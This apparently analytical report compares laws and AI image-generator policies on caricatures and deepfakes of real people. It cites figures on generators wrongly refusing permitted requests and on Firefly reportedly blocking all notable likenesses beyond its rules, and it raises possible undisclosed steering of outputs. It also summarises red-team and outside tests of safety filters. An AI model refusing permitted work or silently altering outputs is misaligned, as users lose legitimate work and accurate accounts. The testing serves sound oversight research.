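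Nine parties agreed on the Danish plan in June 2025, according to the agreement published by the Danish Ministry of Culture. AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), an English translation of the draft, gives a starting date of 31 March 2026. The government later moved the date to July and missed that too. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, announced the bill in October 2026. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), someone had once turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent, and she hoped the law would take effect at the new year. Parliament still had to approve it.

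The Danish bill would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless the imitation is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, as Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports. The research service's summary of the earlier draft lists caricature among the exceptions. An ink caricature doesn't need the exception because it isn't a realistic imitation. The exception matters for lifelike satire, such as a video in which a minister appears to sing about a budget cut.

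NO FAKES has longer exceptions that serve the same purpose. They cover replicas that are the subject of a genuine news report, documentary and biographical portrayals that don't create a false impression of authenticity, and "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody" consistent with the public interest. They don't apply to sexually explicit conduct. If Hachfeld's drawing of Strauß as a copulating pig were redone realistically enough to count as a replica, it could therefore lose its protection as satire.

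| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Must the person be identifiable? | Must the picture look real? | Covers an ink caricature? | Parody, satire or news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (US) | Bill | Yes | Yes | No | Exempt, unless sexually explicit |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US), on forgeries | In force | Yes | Yes | No | No exception by name |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | In force | Yes | No | Yes, if used commercially | Exempt as far as the First Amendment requires |
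| Digital replica laws (California) | In force | Yes | Yes | No | Exempt in the law on dead celebrities |
| Contract law (New York) | In force | Yes, the performer | Yes | No | Not relevant |
| Copyright Act amendment (Denmark) | Bill | Yes | Yes | No | Exempt, unless seriously dangerous misinformation |
| AI Act, on deepfakes (EU) | In force | No, resemblance is enough | Yes | No | Lighter labelling duty |

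### Three drawings outside the realism rules

Suppose a patient asks an image generator for a sexually explicit comic strip about a nurse and posts it where the nurse's colleagues will see it. Anyone can tell that it is a drawing, so it is neither a digital forgery nor a digital replica. The nurse may get some help from the other part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove reported intimate pictures within 48 hours. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that this part may cover more material than the criminal part. Whether it covers drawings is uncertain.

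Suing under federal law would be harder. The Act gives victims no express right to sue. A 2022 statute lets people sue over real intimate pictures, but *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, describes its application to forgeries as unsettled. A comic strip is even further from a real picture than a forgery is. The nurse could try a claim for emotional distress, which *Falwell* probably wouldn't block because the nurse is a private person. If the patient persisted, the nurse could also rely on harassment law. A German prosecutor could consider a charge of insult, as in Hachfeld's case.

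Older law deals much better with cartoon endorsements. If PlayVision had advertised its app with a cartoon of James in a number 23 shirt, the cartoon would not have been a replica under NO FAKES, but James could still have sued over the use of his identity and the false suggestion that he endorsed the app. Muhammad Ali used this kind of reasoning in 1978 to stop the distribution of a drawing, and Tennessee's law covers such a drawing too.

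Private people who are mocked for fun have the weakest protection. A pupil might, for example, share a cartoon of a schoolteacher as a pig eating from a bin. The cartoon isn't sexual or commercial, and it deceives nobody. American courts award damages for emotional distress only when the conduct is extreme and the distress severe, and one insulting cartoon would rarely qualify. A libel claim would fail because the cartoon contains no believable false statement. In Germany the teacher might have a claim under the 1907 statute, since colleagues would recognise the teacher in the pig, or could complain of insult. In the United States the most practical remedy is probably the school's disciplinary rules.

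Legislators may have left these cases out deliberately. It would be hard to write a law that covered the pig but not a local newspaper's cartoon of the head of the school board.

### Deceptive election pictures in court

Many US states also have laws against deceptive AI-made pictures, video and audio of candidates. The best-known challenge to one of these laws concerned a parody. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", released a fake campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris in which a clone of her voice mocked her. Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without that label. California then passed AB 2839, a law against distributing "materially deceptive" content about candidates in the months around an election. It covered digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record.

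Kohls sued. California's law allowed satire and parody with a label, but the lettering had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video. On a phone screen, a label that size would have covered most of his picture. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked nearly all of the law and called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He objected that it went well beyond defamation by covering content that was merely likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. He also said voters and candidates could answer false videos with their own speech. In August 2025 he struck down the law, along with a companion law that made large platforms remove or label such content. He ruled against the companion law because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

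This reasoning draws on *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 U.S. Supreme Court decision about a man who lied about winning the Medal of Honor. The court held that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false. A state therefore has to connect a deceptive picture to a more specific injury, such as fraud or defamation, or show that a narrow law is needed to prevent a serious harm. California's strongest reply is that a fake released the night before an election can change votes before anyone exposes it, and a libel judgment two years later doesn't undo that. This seems a good argument for a short label on lifelike fakes close to polling day, but a much weaker one for a label large enough to obscure a parody.

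Kohls was less successful in Minnesota, which makes it a crime to spread certain election deepfakes. The law covers only pictures or recordings so realistic that a reasonable person would believe they show something the person depicted really said or did. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and an appeal court upheld the refusal. Kohls lacked standing because his labelled parodies were not realistic in that sense and he had no good reason to fear prosecution.

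The two cases suggest that a narrow definition of realism can protect satirists better than a broad definition with an exception for satire. Under Minnesota's approach, a satirist doesn't have to show that the work is funny or add large lettering. But the protection depends on context that can be lost. After Musk's repost, viewers heard a convincing voice without Kohls's label, and some may have believed it. An ink caricature of Harris avoids this problem because it still looks like a drawing without its caption.

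### What happens when someone asks for a picture to come down

Objections to NO FAKES focus more on how platforms would apply it than on its definition. In *Tell Congress*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Trendacosta (2026) warns of "another layer of internet censorship" that would not address the real privacy harms of AI replicas. Among the bill's supporters, the RIAA, the trade body for American record companies, stresses in *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* that the bill expressly protects news reporting and satire.

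Both can be right, because the exceptions apply in court and most disputes would never get there. Suppose a user posts a lifelike satirical video of a senator, and the senator's office sends the platform a notice. The platform keeps its legal protection if it removes the video as soon as is feasible, so removing satire by mistake costs it almost nothing. If it leaves the video up and a court later rules against it, it owes at least $25,000. If it has not made a good faith effort to follow the bill's procedures, it owes $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 for one video, a limit it would reach after 150 displays.

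The user can send a counter-notice. The sponsors added this option to the 2026 version to protect free speech, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. The counter-notice must have a handwritten signature witnessed by a notary, a statement under penalty of perjury and the user's agreement to face a lawsuit, while the senator's notice needs only an electronic signature and a statement of good faith. Even after a counter-notice, the platform may choose whether to restore the video, and it has to wait at least 14 days, by which time a joke about Tuesday's debate is worth little.

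The sponsors included some safeguards. A sender who knowingly misrepresents a picture as an unauthorised replica owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the satire exception in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. A platform that reasonably believed a picture was not a replica owes only the actual damages. This second safeguard is valuable for cartoons, since a platform can easily defend the belief that an ink drawing is not "highly realistic". It is less useful for lifelike satire, where the dispute is over whether the satire exception applies rather than whether the picture is a replica.

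The bill would also not make most makers of image generators liable. They would be liable for supplying a tool only if it is designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for that use. A general-purpose generator fits none of these descriptions, so its maker would still have to decide which pictures of real people to allow.

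Congress had not passed NO FAKES by early December 2026. In *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the law firm Manatt counts the May 2026 version as the fourth in about three years and thought it might have the best chance yet. Eight Democrats and eight Republicans sponsored it in the Senate. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June, although S&P Global reports that the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns. On 30 September Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

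If Congress passes the bill, it would override state laws on digital replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on 2 January 2025 and those about sexually explicit or election-related replicas. California's replica laws took effect one day before that date, so they would remain in force. The bill would not affect state claims over ordinary cartoons, which are not digital replicas, so cartoonists would still face the states' differing tests.

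## What image generators' rules say and how they are enforced

The companies that make general-purpose image generators mostly decide for themselves which pictures of real people to allow. They publish rules for users and run safety filters, which can block a request, an uploaded picture or a finished image. The filters often don't match the rules, since a filter may block a picture that the rules permit, and every filter lets through some pictures that the rules forbid.

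The general policies of OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI don't mention caricature, cartoons, satire or parody. They use broader words such as "deceive", "harass" and "offensive", so a cartoonist has to guess how each company interprets them.

### OpenAI's rules for pictures

OpenAI used to try to stop its DALL·E generators from drawing public figures at all. This recognisability rule was blunt, since it banned ink cartoons as well as fake photographs. In the month before the 2024 US election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates on the two main parties' tickets, according to Greene et al. (2025).

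OpenAI changed its policy in March 2025, when it built image generation into ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. In its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), it said it would no longer block pictures just because they showed adult public figures. It would instead try to block particular kinds of picture, including violent, hateful and erotic ones that broke its policies, and photorealistic pictures of public figures who are minors. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI said the change made room for educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

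OpenAI let public figures opt out of having their "depiction" generated and treated those who didn't as having consented. It made no separate provision for drawings, so a prime minister who filled in the opt-out form would presumably stop cartoons of her as well as fake photographs, a power she doesn't have over newspapers.

The opt-out would do little for a schoolteacher, because the generator probably hasn't learned the teacher's face. The danger is that someone will upload a photograph. In *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI told users not to edit pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent. The rule covers people who haven't objected, and it applies whatever the style of the result. A pupil who uploads the staff photograph and asks for the teacher to be turned into a pig has broken the rule even if the pig is an obvious cartoon.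 So has a user who uploads an agency photograph of the prime minister to get a caricature, although OpenAI would let the same user ask for the caricature by name.

OpenAI can't enforce this rule by looking at the upload, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it is the user or has agreed. Refusing every uploaded face would have blocked the caricature trend of February 2026, in which people uploaded pictures of themselves.

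A separate clause covers all of the company's products. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), last updated with effect from 20 November, bar users from using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A picture breaks this rule only if the person hasn't consented and the picture could confuse people about whether it is authentic. OpenAI describes a likeness as "including" a photorealistic image, so it evidently counts some other pictures as likenesses too. But a user doesn't need the prime minister's consent for an ink drawing of her as a ship's captain, because nobody would think it was authentic.

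A cartoon endorsement is harder to classify. Viewers of a cartoon of LeBron James advertising a betting app would know it was a drawing but might still think he had approved the ad. OpenAI doesn't explain whether "authenticity" refers only to the picture or also to what the picture implies.

OpenAI's bans on harassment, defamation and non-consensual intimate content apply whether or not an image is realistic, so they cover a patient's explicit comic strip about a nurse. OpenAI also forbids political campaigning, so a user may generate an image of a prime minister steering her ship onto the rocks as a joke, but not for an opposition party's leaflet.

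### Sora and the complaints of October 2025

OpenAI moved towards consent much faster for video than for images. Its Sora app, which made short videos with sound, became popular in the autumn of 2025, and users made clips of the actor Bryan Cranston without his agreement. The families of the comedians Robin Williams and George Carlin and of Martin Luther King Jr. also objected to videos of their dead relatives. OpenAI and the King estate jointly announced that the company had paused videos of King while it strengthened its safeguards. They acknowledged a free speech interest in depicting historical figures but gave families the final say.

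The talent agencies wanted more than safeguards, and United Talent Agency insisted on consent, credit and compensation for its clients (MPR News, 2025). On 20 October OpenAI, Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the agencies issued a joint statement about protecting voices and likenesses. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) described the result as an end to videos with celebrities' likenesses or voices.

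In the same year, OpenAI let users request still pictures of a famous actor unless he objected, but blocked requests for videos of him without his consent. Realism may explain part of the difference, because a lifelike video with a cloned voice deceives people more easily than a still drawing. But Sora could also make animated cartoons, and MacRumors mentions no exception for them. Organised pressure from unions and agencies probably explains the rest. None of them was negotiating for the politicians whom users most often want to mock.

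### Google, Midjourney, xAI and Adobe

Google's rule is the closest to a pure realism rule, though it depends on the user's intent as well as on how the picture looks. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids impersonating a living or dead person without explicit disclosure, "in order to deceive". A cartoon that nobody could mistake for real easily passes this rule. But the policy also forbids content that facilitates "the insulting of others", and many caricatures are insults. Google may make exceptions for artistic work or where public benefits outweigh the harm, and its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also mentions journalistic uses. A cartoonist has no way to claim an exception in advance.

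Google's rule tests for deception, but its descriptions of enforcement are stricter and also refer to consent and fame. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on how it finds violations, lists using someone's image without their consent as an example of misuse and doesn't mention deception there. Hoag and colleagues point out that Google also documents safeguards for celebrities that work on both the request and the finished image.

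Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* prohibit pictures of any real person, famous or not, that might be used to harass or defame that person or do other harm. They also prohibit "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" and pictures made for political campaigns or to influence an election. These bans apply whether or not a picture is realistic. Read literally, they would exclude Hachfeld's drawing of Strauß as a pig, and probably much of what editorial cartoonists publish in an election year.

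In an early message to users, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, wrote that political satire in China was "pretty not-okay" and that access for people there mattered more than users' ability to make satire. "We just want to minimize drama," he added. Boucher, a blogger who found that Midjourney had begun blocking US politicians, quotes the message from the Washington Post. The message is old and concerned one country, but a ban on "inflammatory" pictures is consistent with the aim of minimizing drama.

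xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. In the policy that took effect in August, SpaceXSI (2026) forbids deceptive impersonation, which is a realism rule, and several kinds of harm that don't depend on realism. Users may not depict a person's likeness pornographically, show a person in a defamatory manner or portray them "in a false light". False light is a legal term in the United States for publicity that gives people a misleading and highly offensive impression of someone. Lawyers would say that a grotesque cartoon misleads nobody, so the prime minister as a drunken captain should be acceptable. A user without legal training could easily conclude the opposite.

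The list is longer than in an earlier version, which forbade only violating a person's privacy or right to publicity and making pornographic likenesses. Between the two versions, there was a scandal over sexualised pictures of women and children made with Grok. In January 2026 xAI blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Tatva's *X bans Grok from bikini edits on real people* reports that users could still make such pictures of imaginary characters. To apply that distinction to a picture made from words alone, a filter has to work out whether the face belongs to a real person. Face recognition software does this badly for stylised pictures and for people who are not in its database.

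Adobe, which makes Photoshop and the image generator Firefly, bases its rule on likenesses on the law. Its guidelines for generative AI prohibit content that violates other people's privacy or publicity rights, so whether a user may put a film star's caricature on a mug depends on where the user lives and, in California, on how a judge would apply the Three Stooges test. Firefly itself may be much stricter. In October 2025, a user complained that it had declined a request mentioning the US president. A volunteer called J E L replied in the forum thread *Limitation of Adobe Generative AI User Guidelines* that Firefly blocks likenesses of all notable people, living or dead. The reply isn't an official statement from Adobe, but if it is accurate, Firefly refuses pictures that Adobe's written rule would usually allow.

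| Company | Rule about real people | Kind of rule | A mocking cartoon of the prime minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, typed requests | No unconsented likeness that could confuse authenticity; public figures can opt out | Consent and realism combined | Allowed unless she has opted out |
| OpenAI, uploaded pictures | No editing without explicit consent | Consent | Forbidden unless she agrees |
| Google | No undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Close to realism | Allowed unless it counts as an insult |
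| Midjourney | Nothing that could harass, defame or harm; nothing offensive about public figures | Harm | Doubtful |
| xAI | No deceptive impersonation, pornographic likeness, defamation or false light | Harm, plus realism for impersonation | Probably allowed |
| Adobe | No violation of privacy or publicity rights | Whatever the law requires | Allowed where the law allows it |

### Meta's three-day feature

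On 7 July 2026, Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image, with a feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a generated picture. The person received no notice and had to opt out to prevent it, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to opt out, and Creative Artists Agency, which represents many film stars, also objected (Straight Arrow News, *Meta suddenly retracts new ‘gross’ AI feature*). Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. It said it had meant to give people control over whether others could use their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). It announced the withdrawal in a note added to its original launch post (PPC Land, *Meta drops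 Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers*).

Meta's opt-out was formally similar to OpenAI's, but it affected far more people. Meta's feature supplied the photographs that a generator lacks for private people, so users could generate images of anyone with a public account, as they could of a film star. A schoolteacher with a public account would have had to learn about the feature, find the setting and change it before a pupil used the feature to make images of them.

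The dispute was about consent and had little to do with realism, since a cartoon of the teacher would have used the same photographs as a lifelike picture. Meta removed only the tagging feature. Muse Image still accepted photographs as input, so a user who had saved the teacher's picture could upload it instead.

### How OpenAI's filters work

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes three checks. Software first examines the wording of a request and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator. A second program, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks the text and any uploaded pictures. If it finds no violation, the generator makes the image, and the safety reasoning model checks the result before the user sees it.

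Only the last check could catch an unrequested likeness of a real person, such as the clothing model in the training data, and only if the program recognises the face.

OpenAI tested the system with requests written to produce every kind of forbidden image, including violent and sexual ones. Another program judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI tested both a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request and can search the web before making the image.

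| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of those, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of those, caught by the request check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of those, caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

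The filters did noticeably worse in thinking mode, but users would have seen about the same share of forbidden images. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, so the filters had fewer forbidden images to catch, though these were perhaps harder to detect. In standard mode, the image check caught 129 images that the request check missed, and the request check caught 60 that the image check missed. The request check alone would have let through more than a fifth of the forbidden images.

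For Images 2.5, OpenAI kept the same structure and added a check for malicious edits that considers an uploaded picture together with the request. It now reports whether each test request ended in an acceptable image, a block or a forbidden image that the user would have seen. These are the percentages for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models behind the product.

| Type of test request | Acceptable image | Blocked | Forbidden image shown |
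|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 |
| Other | 74.5 | 23.9 | 1.64 |

The other new model, Flare, showed forbidden images for 1.41 per cent of requests overall, and Images 2.0 did so for 1.64 per cent of the same requests. OpenAI found none of the differences between the models statistically significant, and some rest on very few cases. The political results for Sunburst, Flare and Images 2.0 (0.35, 0.71 and 1.06 per cent) are consistent with one, two and three failures in about 283 requests. Images 2.0 had a rate of 0.9 per cent in OpenAI's April test, so the newer test was probably harder or judged more strictly, and figures from the two system cards can't be compared directly.

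OpenAI has no separate row for pictures of real people. It puts fabricated or compromising depictions of them in the "Other" category, together with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to get round the filters and image-based requests. Readers therefore cannot tell from the 1.64 per cent how often the filters missed a fake photograph of a politician, or from the 23.9 per cent how many of the blocked pictures were jokes about a religious leader. OpenAI describes everything in the category as something to protect against. This seems to conflict with its March 2025 statement that satire was a reason to allow pictures of public figures, unless the company means only satire that also breaks another rule.

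The 2026 results also omit how often the filters block pictures that the rules allow, which matters to cartoonists. OpenAI published this figure for GPT-4o in 2025. When it replayed conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards, the filters alone prevented forbidden output 95.5 per cent of the time and wrongly refused 5.9 per cent of permitted requests. When ChatGPT could also refuse requests itself, prevention rose to 97.1 per cent, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 per cent. For requests that resembled ordinary use, wrongful refusals stayed below 1 per cent.

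Most users would therefore never be wrongly refused, but those who ask for pictures near the limit of the rules often are. A cruel caricature of a politician is probably nearer that limit than a birthday card, though this is a guess because OpenAI's figures don't separate caricatures.

To protect children, OpenAI's 2025 system included a program that sorts uploaded pictures by whether they show no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. On nearly 4,000 test images, it found 99 per cent of the photorealistic people, and 90.5 per cent of the pictures it flagged did contain one. By my arithmetic, it wrongly flagged roughly one in nine of the other pictures. Its advantage is that it needs no list of protected people and works as well for an unknown face as for a famous one.

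### What outside testers found

Companies choose the requests for their own tests, so independent tests are a useful check. Hoag and colleagues' March 2026 test of fourteen generators used 1,809 requests, some with the subject's name and some without. The requests covered 201 subjects, including 46 celebrities. The rest were fictional characters or logos.

Refusal rates ranged from about 1 per cent for three commercial models from Stability AI to about 50 per cent for Amazon's Titan Image G2. Three open models, run locally, refused no requests. Models from the same company had similar rates, which suggests that each company applies one set of filters, or one policy, to all its products. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused nearly every request that named a subject, except when the subject was a logo. These companies in effect have a rule against naming recognisable subjects, whatever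 their written policies.

The rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see. Every named request stated the subject's occupation or franchise, and a language model wrote many of the descriptions. Both may have made the requests easier for a filter to spot.

Generators refused requests for celebrities less often than for any other category except logos, but produced recognisable pictures of them least often. Of 56 requests for the actor Daniel Craig, the generators refused 7 and produced a recognisable Craig in 19, which leaves 30 pictures in which the detector didn't find him. Of the 56 for Wonder Woman, they refused 15 and produced her in 40, which leaves one picture in which the detector didn't find her.

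There are at least three possible reasons why the detector didn't find Craig in thirty cases. The generators may not have learned his face well enough to produce it, especially from requests that only described him. Companies may steer their models away from real faces without telling the user. Or the detector may have missed him. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Undisclosed steering would matter most to users, because they would get a stranger's face instead of a refusal.

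The detector is a weak point because it was right only 67.7 per cent of the time. A program that always answered "no" would have been right 53.5 per cent of the time, since that share of the pictures used to check the detector didn't contain the subject. The team instructed the detector to count any depiction, including "stylized" and altered ones. It judged the pictures without the request, like a reader who sees a cartoon without a caption. The results also combine photographs and drawings, so they don't show whether filters treat a cartoon of Craig more leniently than a photograph.

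Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, looked at realism instead. They asked six image generators for fake election material in the spring of 2026 and again in October, just before the US midterm elections. In the spring, all six produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about ineligible voters. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had made real improvements by October.

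That company was OpenAI. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT sometimes produced realistic fakes in the spring but consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons in October. For the memo, ChatGPT's faster version drew a cartoon and its slower version refused. Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. An invisible one remained, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), and the other three generators had changed little.

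ChatGPT applies a realism rule when it draws a requested scene as a cartoon, so that nobody can take the picture for evidence. That solves the problem the Brennan researchers were studying, because most of their scenes showed invented people or documents. It would solve less if the picture showed a real, recognisable election official stuffing a ballot box, because the cartoon would still accuse the official of fraud, and OpenAI's ban on defamation has no exception for drawings.

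NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested requests about real candidates in the same month and got a much worse result for OpenAI. Its report, *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), found that OpenAI's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80 per cent of cases. *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) reported that in an earlier NewsGuard test, in December 2025, Google's Nano Banana Pro illustrated all 30 false claims the testers tried, some of them about politicians.

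The Brennan Center and NewsGuard results for OpenAI don't necessarily conflict. A filter can easily link words such as "ballot" and "fraud" to a forbidden topic, but a request for a candidate at a party or in a hospital bed may contain nothing suspicious except the name. OpenAI stopped treating a politician's name as a reason to refuse in March 2025.

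## Four arguments about where the line should fall

If a company no longer refuses a request just because it names a politician, it needs some other reason to refuse some pictures of that politician and allow others. Unions, talent agencies, AI companies, campaigners and law professors have offered reasons, most of which are versions of four arguments. People seldom spell these arguments out, so the numbered steps below are reconstructions. In each argument, the last step should follow from the earlier ones.

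### Stylised pictures are not likenesses

1. A picture is a likeness only if it reproduces how a person really looks.
2. A stylised picture does not reproduce how a person really looks.
3. Only likenesses need a rule.
4. So stylised pictures need no rule.

A user might well argue this way after a filter blocks their cartoon, but organisations seldom do. The nearest official position is in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which recommended a federal law on digital replicas. According to HHR Art Law, the office wanted the law to exclude pictures that "merely evoke an individual". But the office was choosing what a new law should cover, and it did not deny that a drawing can show someone. JD Supra's *AI and Deepfakes* adds that the office advised Congress not to override state law completely, and some state law covers drawings.

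The argument depends on an ambiguity in "how a person really looks". If the phrase means accurate proportions, many stylised pictures pass the test, including Saderup's charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. A caricature fails it, but viewers still know who it shows. If only accurate pictures are called likenesses, the claim that only likenesses need a rule becomes false, because Muhammad Ali had the same reason to object to *Playgirl*'s drawing of him whatever people called it.

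This reply holds even if people recognise caricatures no better than accurate pictures. The argument for ignoring drawings works only if hardly anyone recognises the person in them, and none of the experiments with known faces came near that result, even where caricatures did slightly worse than accurate drawings. If exaggeration reduced the number of voters who recognised the prime minister in a cartoon from 80 in 100 to 64, she would still have all the same complaints.

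A better defence of cartoons is that viewers can tell from the drawn style that somebody made the scene up, and that software can detect ink and flat colour without identifying who is in the picture. Both points are sound, but they are reasons to permit a picture even though it identifies someone. They support a rule based on realism, not the claim that the picture shows nobody.

Cartoonists have little use for the argument either. Creative Frontier's *Stop Them Damned Pictures* points out that Thomas Nast's nineteenth-century cartoons mocking the New York political boss William Tweed worked because they looked like Tweed. Some cartoonists do object to AI, but for other reasons. In The Daily Cartoonist's *Ohman Informs the Public re*, the cartoonist Ohman complains about someone who ran drawings by Pedro Molina and Rick McKee through an AI program and posted nearly identical versions under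 his own signature. Ohman objects to the copying of an artist's work, not the use of a politician's face.

### One face on a slider

A slider could set the exaggeration level of a plain line drawing of the prime minister without her hair or glasses. At −1 the drawing becomes the norm face, as would a drawing of any other woman, so it shows the prime minister no more than it shows anyone else. At 0 the drawing is accurate, and above 0 her chin keeps growing.

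The next table gives invented figures for the share of viewers who would name her without a caption.

| Exaggeration level | Her colleagues | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 60% | 25% |
| 0 | 98% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 85% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 20% | 5% |

If half of an audience must recognise her for the drawing to be a likeness, and the shares change evenly between rows, it is a likeness for her colleagues at settings from about −0.6 to 1.6 and for voters from about −0.3 to 1.2. If nine in ten viewers must recognise her, it is not a likeness for voters at any setting, even when it is perfectly accurate. So where likeness begins and ends depends on the audience and the share of it that must recognise her, as well as on the face.

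The upper limit on exaggeration also depends on who is drawing, since an artist who enlarges the chin but keeps the mouth intact could presumably go much further than Brennan's program. The experiments didn't test enough exaggeration to show where recognition of a plain line drawing usually fails.

At the lower end, a drawing of one person can become a drawing of another. If the prime minister's chin is shortened to the length of the newsreader's, for example, the drawing can end up showing the newsreader instead.

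If the silver bob and red glasses are restored, many voters would recognise her even at −1, because the hair and glasses are enough to identify her on their own. There may then be no point on the slider where the likeness begins.

Philipon's defence of his pear drawings relied on a similar puzzle. No single step turned the king into a pear, but the king's portrait and the pear are still different pictures. People can be sure about both ends of a scale without knowing where to divide it. Fahey's procedure in the Lohan case allows for this, since the judge dismisses the hopeless claims and a jury decides the close ones.

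A filter has to block a picture or let it through, so its designer needs a number. How much the number matters depends on what happens next. If recognition gives the prime minister a veto, moving the starting point from −0.3 to −0.6 lets her block more drawings. If recognition only prompts a further look at what the drawing does, a mistake about an ordinary political cartoon does little harm, because the cartoon will pass anyway. A company that uses recognition this way can choose a loose setting, though somebody then has to deal with the extra false alarms.

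### Every likeness needs consent

1. Any picture that viewers recognise as a particular person is a likeness of that person.
2. People have a right to control every use of their likeness.
3. So every likeness needs the consent of the person it shows.

The talent agencies come closest to this view. During the dispute over OpenAI's Sora app, Creative Artists Agency said that "control, permission for use and compensation is a fundamental right" (TheWrap's *CAA Takes Hard Line Against OpenAI's Sora*). WME, a rival agency, told OpenAI that it was opting out all of its clients (eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*). OpenAI later signed a joint statement endorsing a national standard that would bar anyone from using performers' voices and likenesses without permission (SAMDB's *Association of Talent Agents, United Talent Agency, Creative Artists Agency also Join*).

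In the statements cited here, SAG-AFTRA and its general counsel are discussing performers and lifelike video, and neither asks for a veto over cartoons of politicians. The union calls for a "consent-based framework", and its general counsel, Bennett (2026), defends a right that covers digital replicas in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound*. The union has also said that control over digital clones "cannot harm the freedom of expression our industry relies upon", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*. Actors are paid to play real people, so they would lose work if there were a right to veto every recognisable portrayal.

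The first line, recognition by viewers, follows from what "likeness" means, but it produces an odd result for people who look alike. Most viewers who recognise one identical twin in a portrait would also accept it as the other. If each twin controls every picture that viewers recognise as that twin, neither can publish their own portrait without the other's consent. Counting only the twin whom the maker meant would avoid this, but the maker's intention would then determine whose consent is needed, and a user who did mean to draw someone could deny it.

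The argument rests on a right to control one's likeness, and there is a serious case for that right. In *Reframing Deepfakes*, a taxonomy of the subject, law professor Rothman (2026) argues that losing control over one's name, image and voice damages autonomy and self-determination. That supports a good deal of control, but not control over every use, because people who deserve exposure have the strongest motive to refuse permission. Tweed, for example, would hardly have allowed Nast to caricature him, and Nast didn't need his permission.

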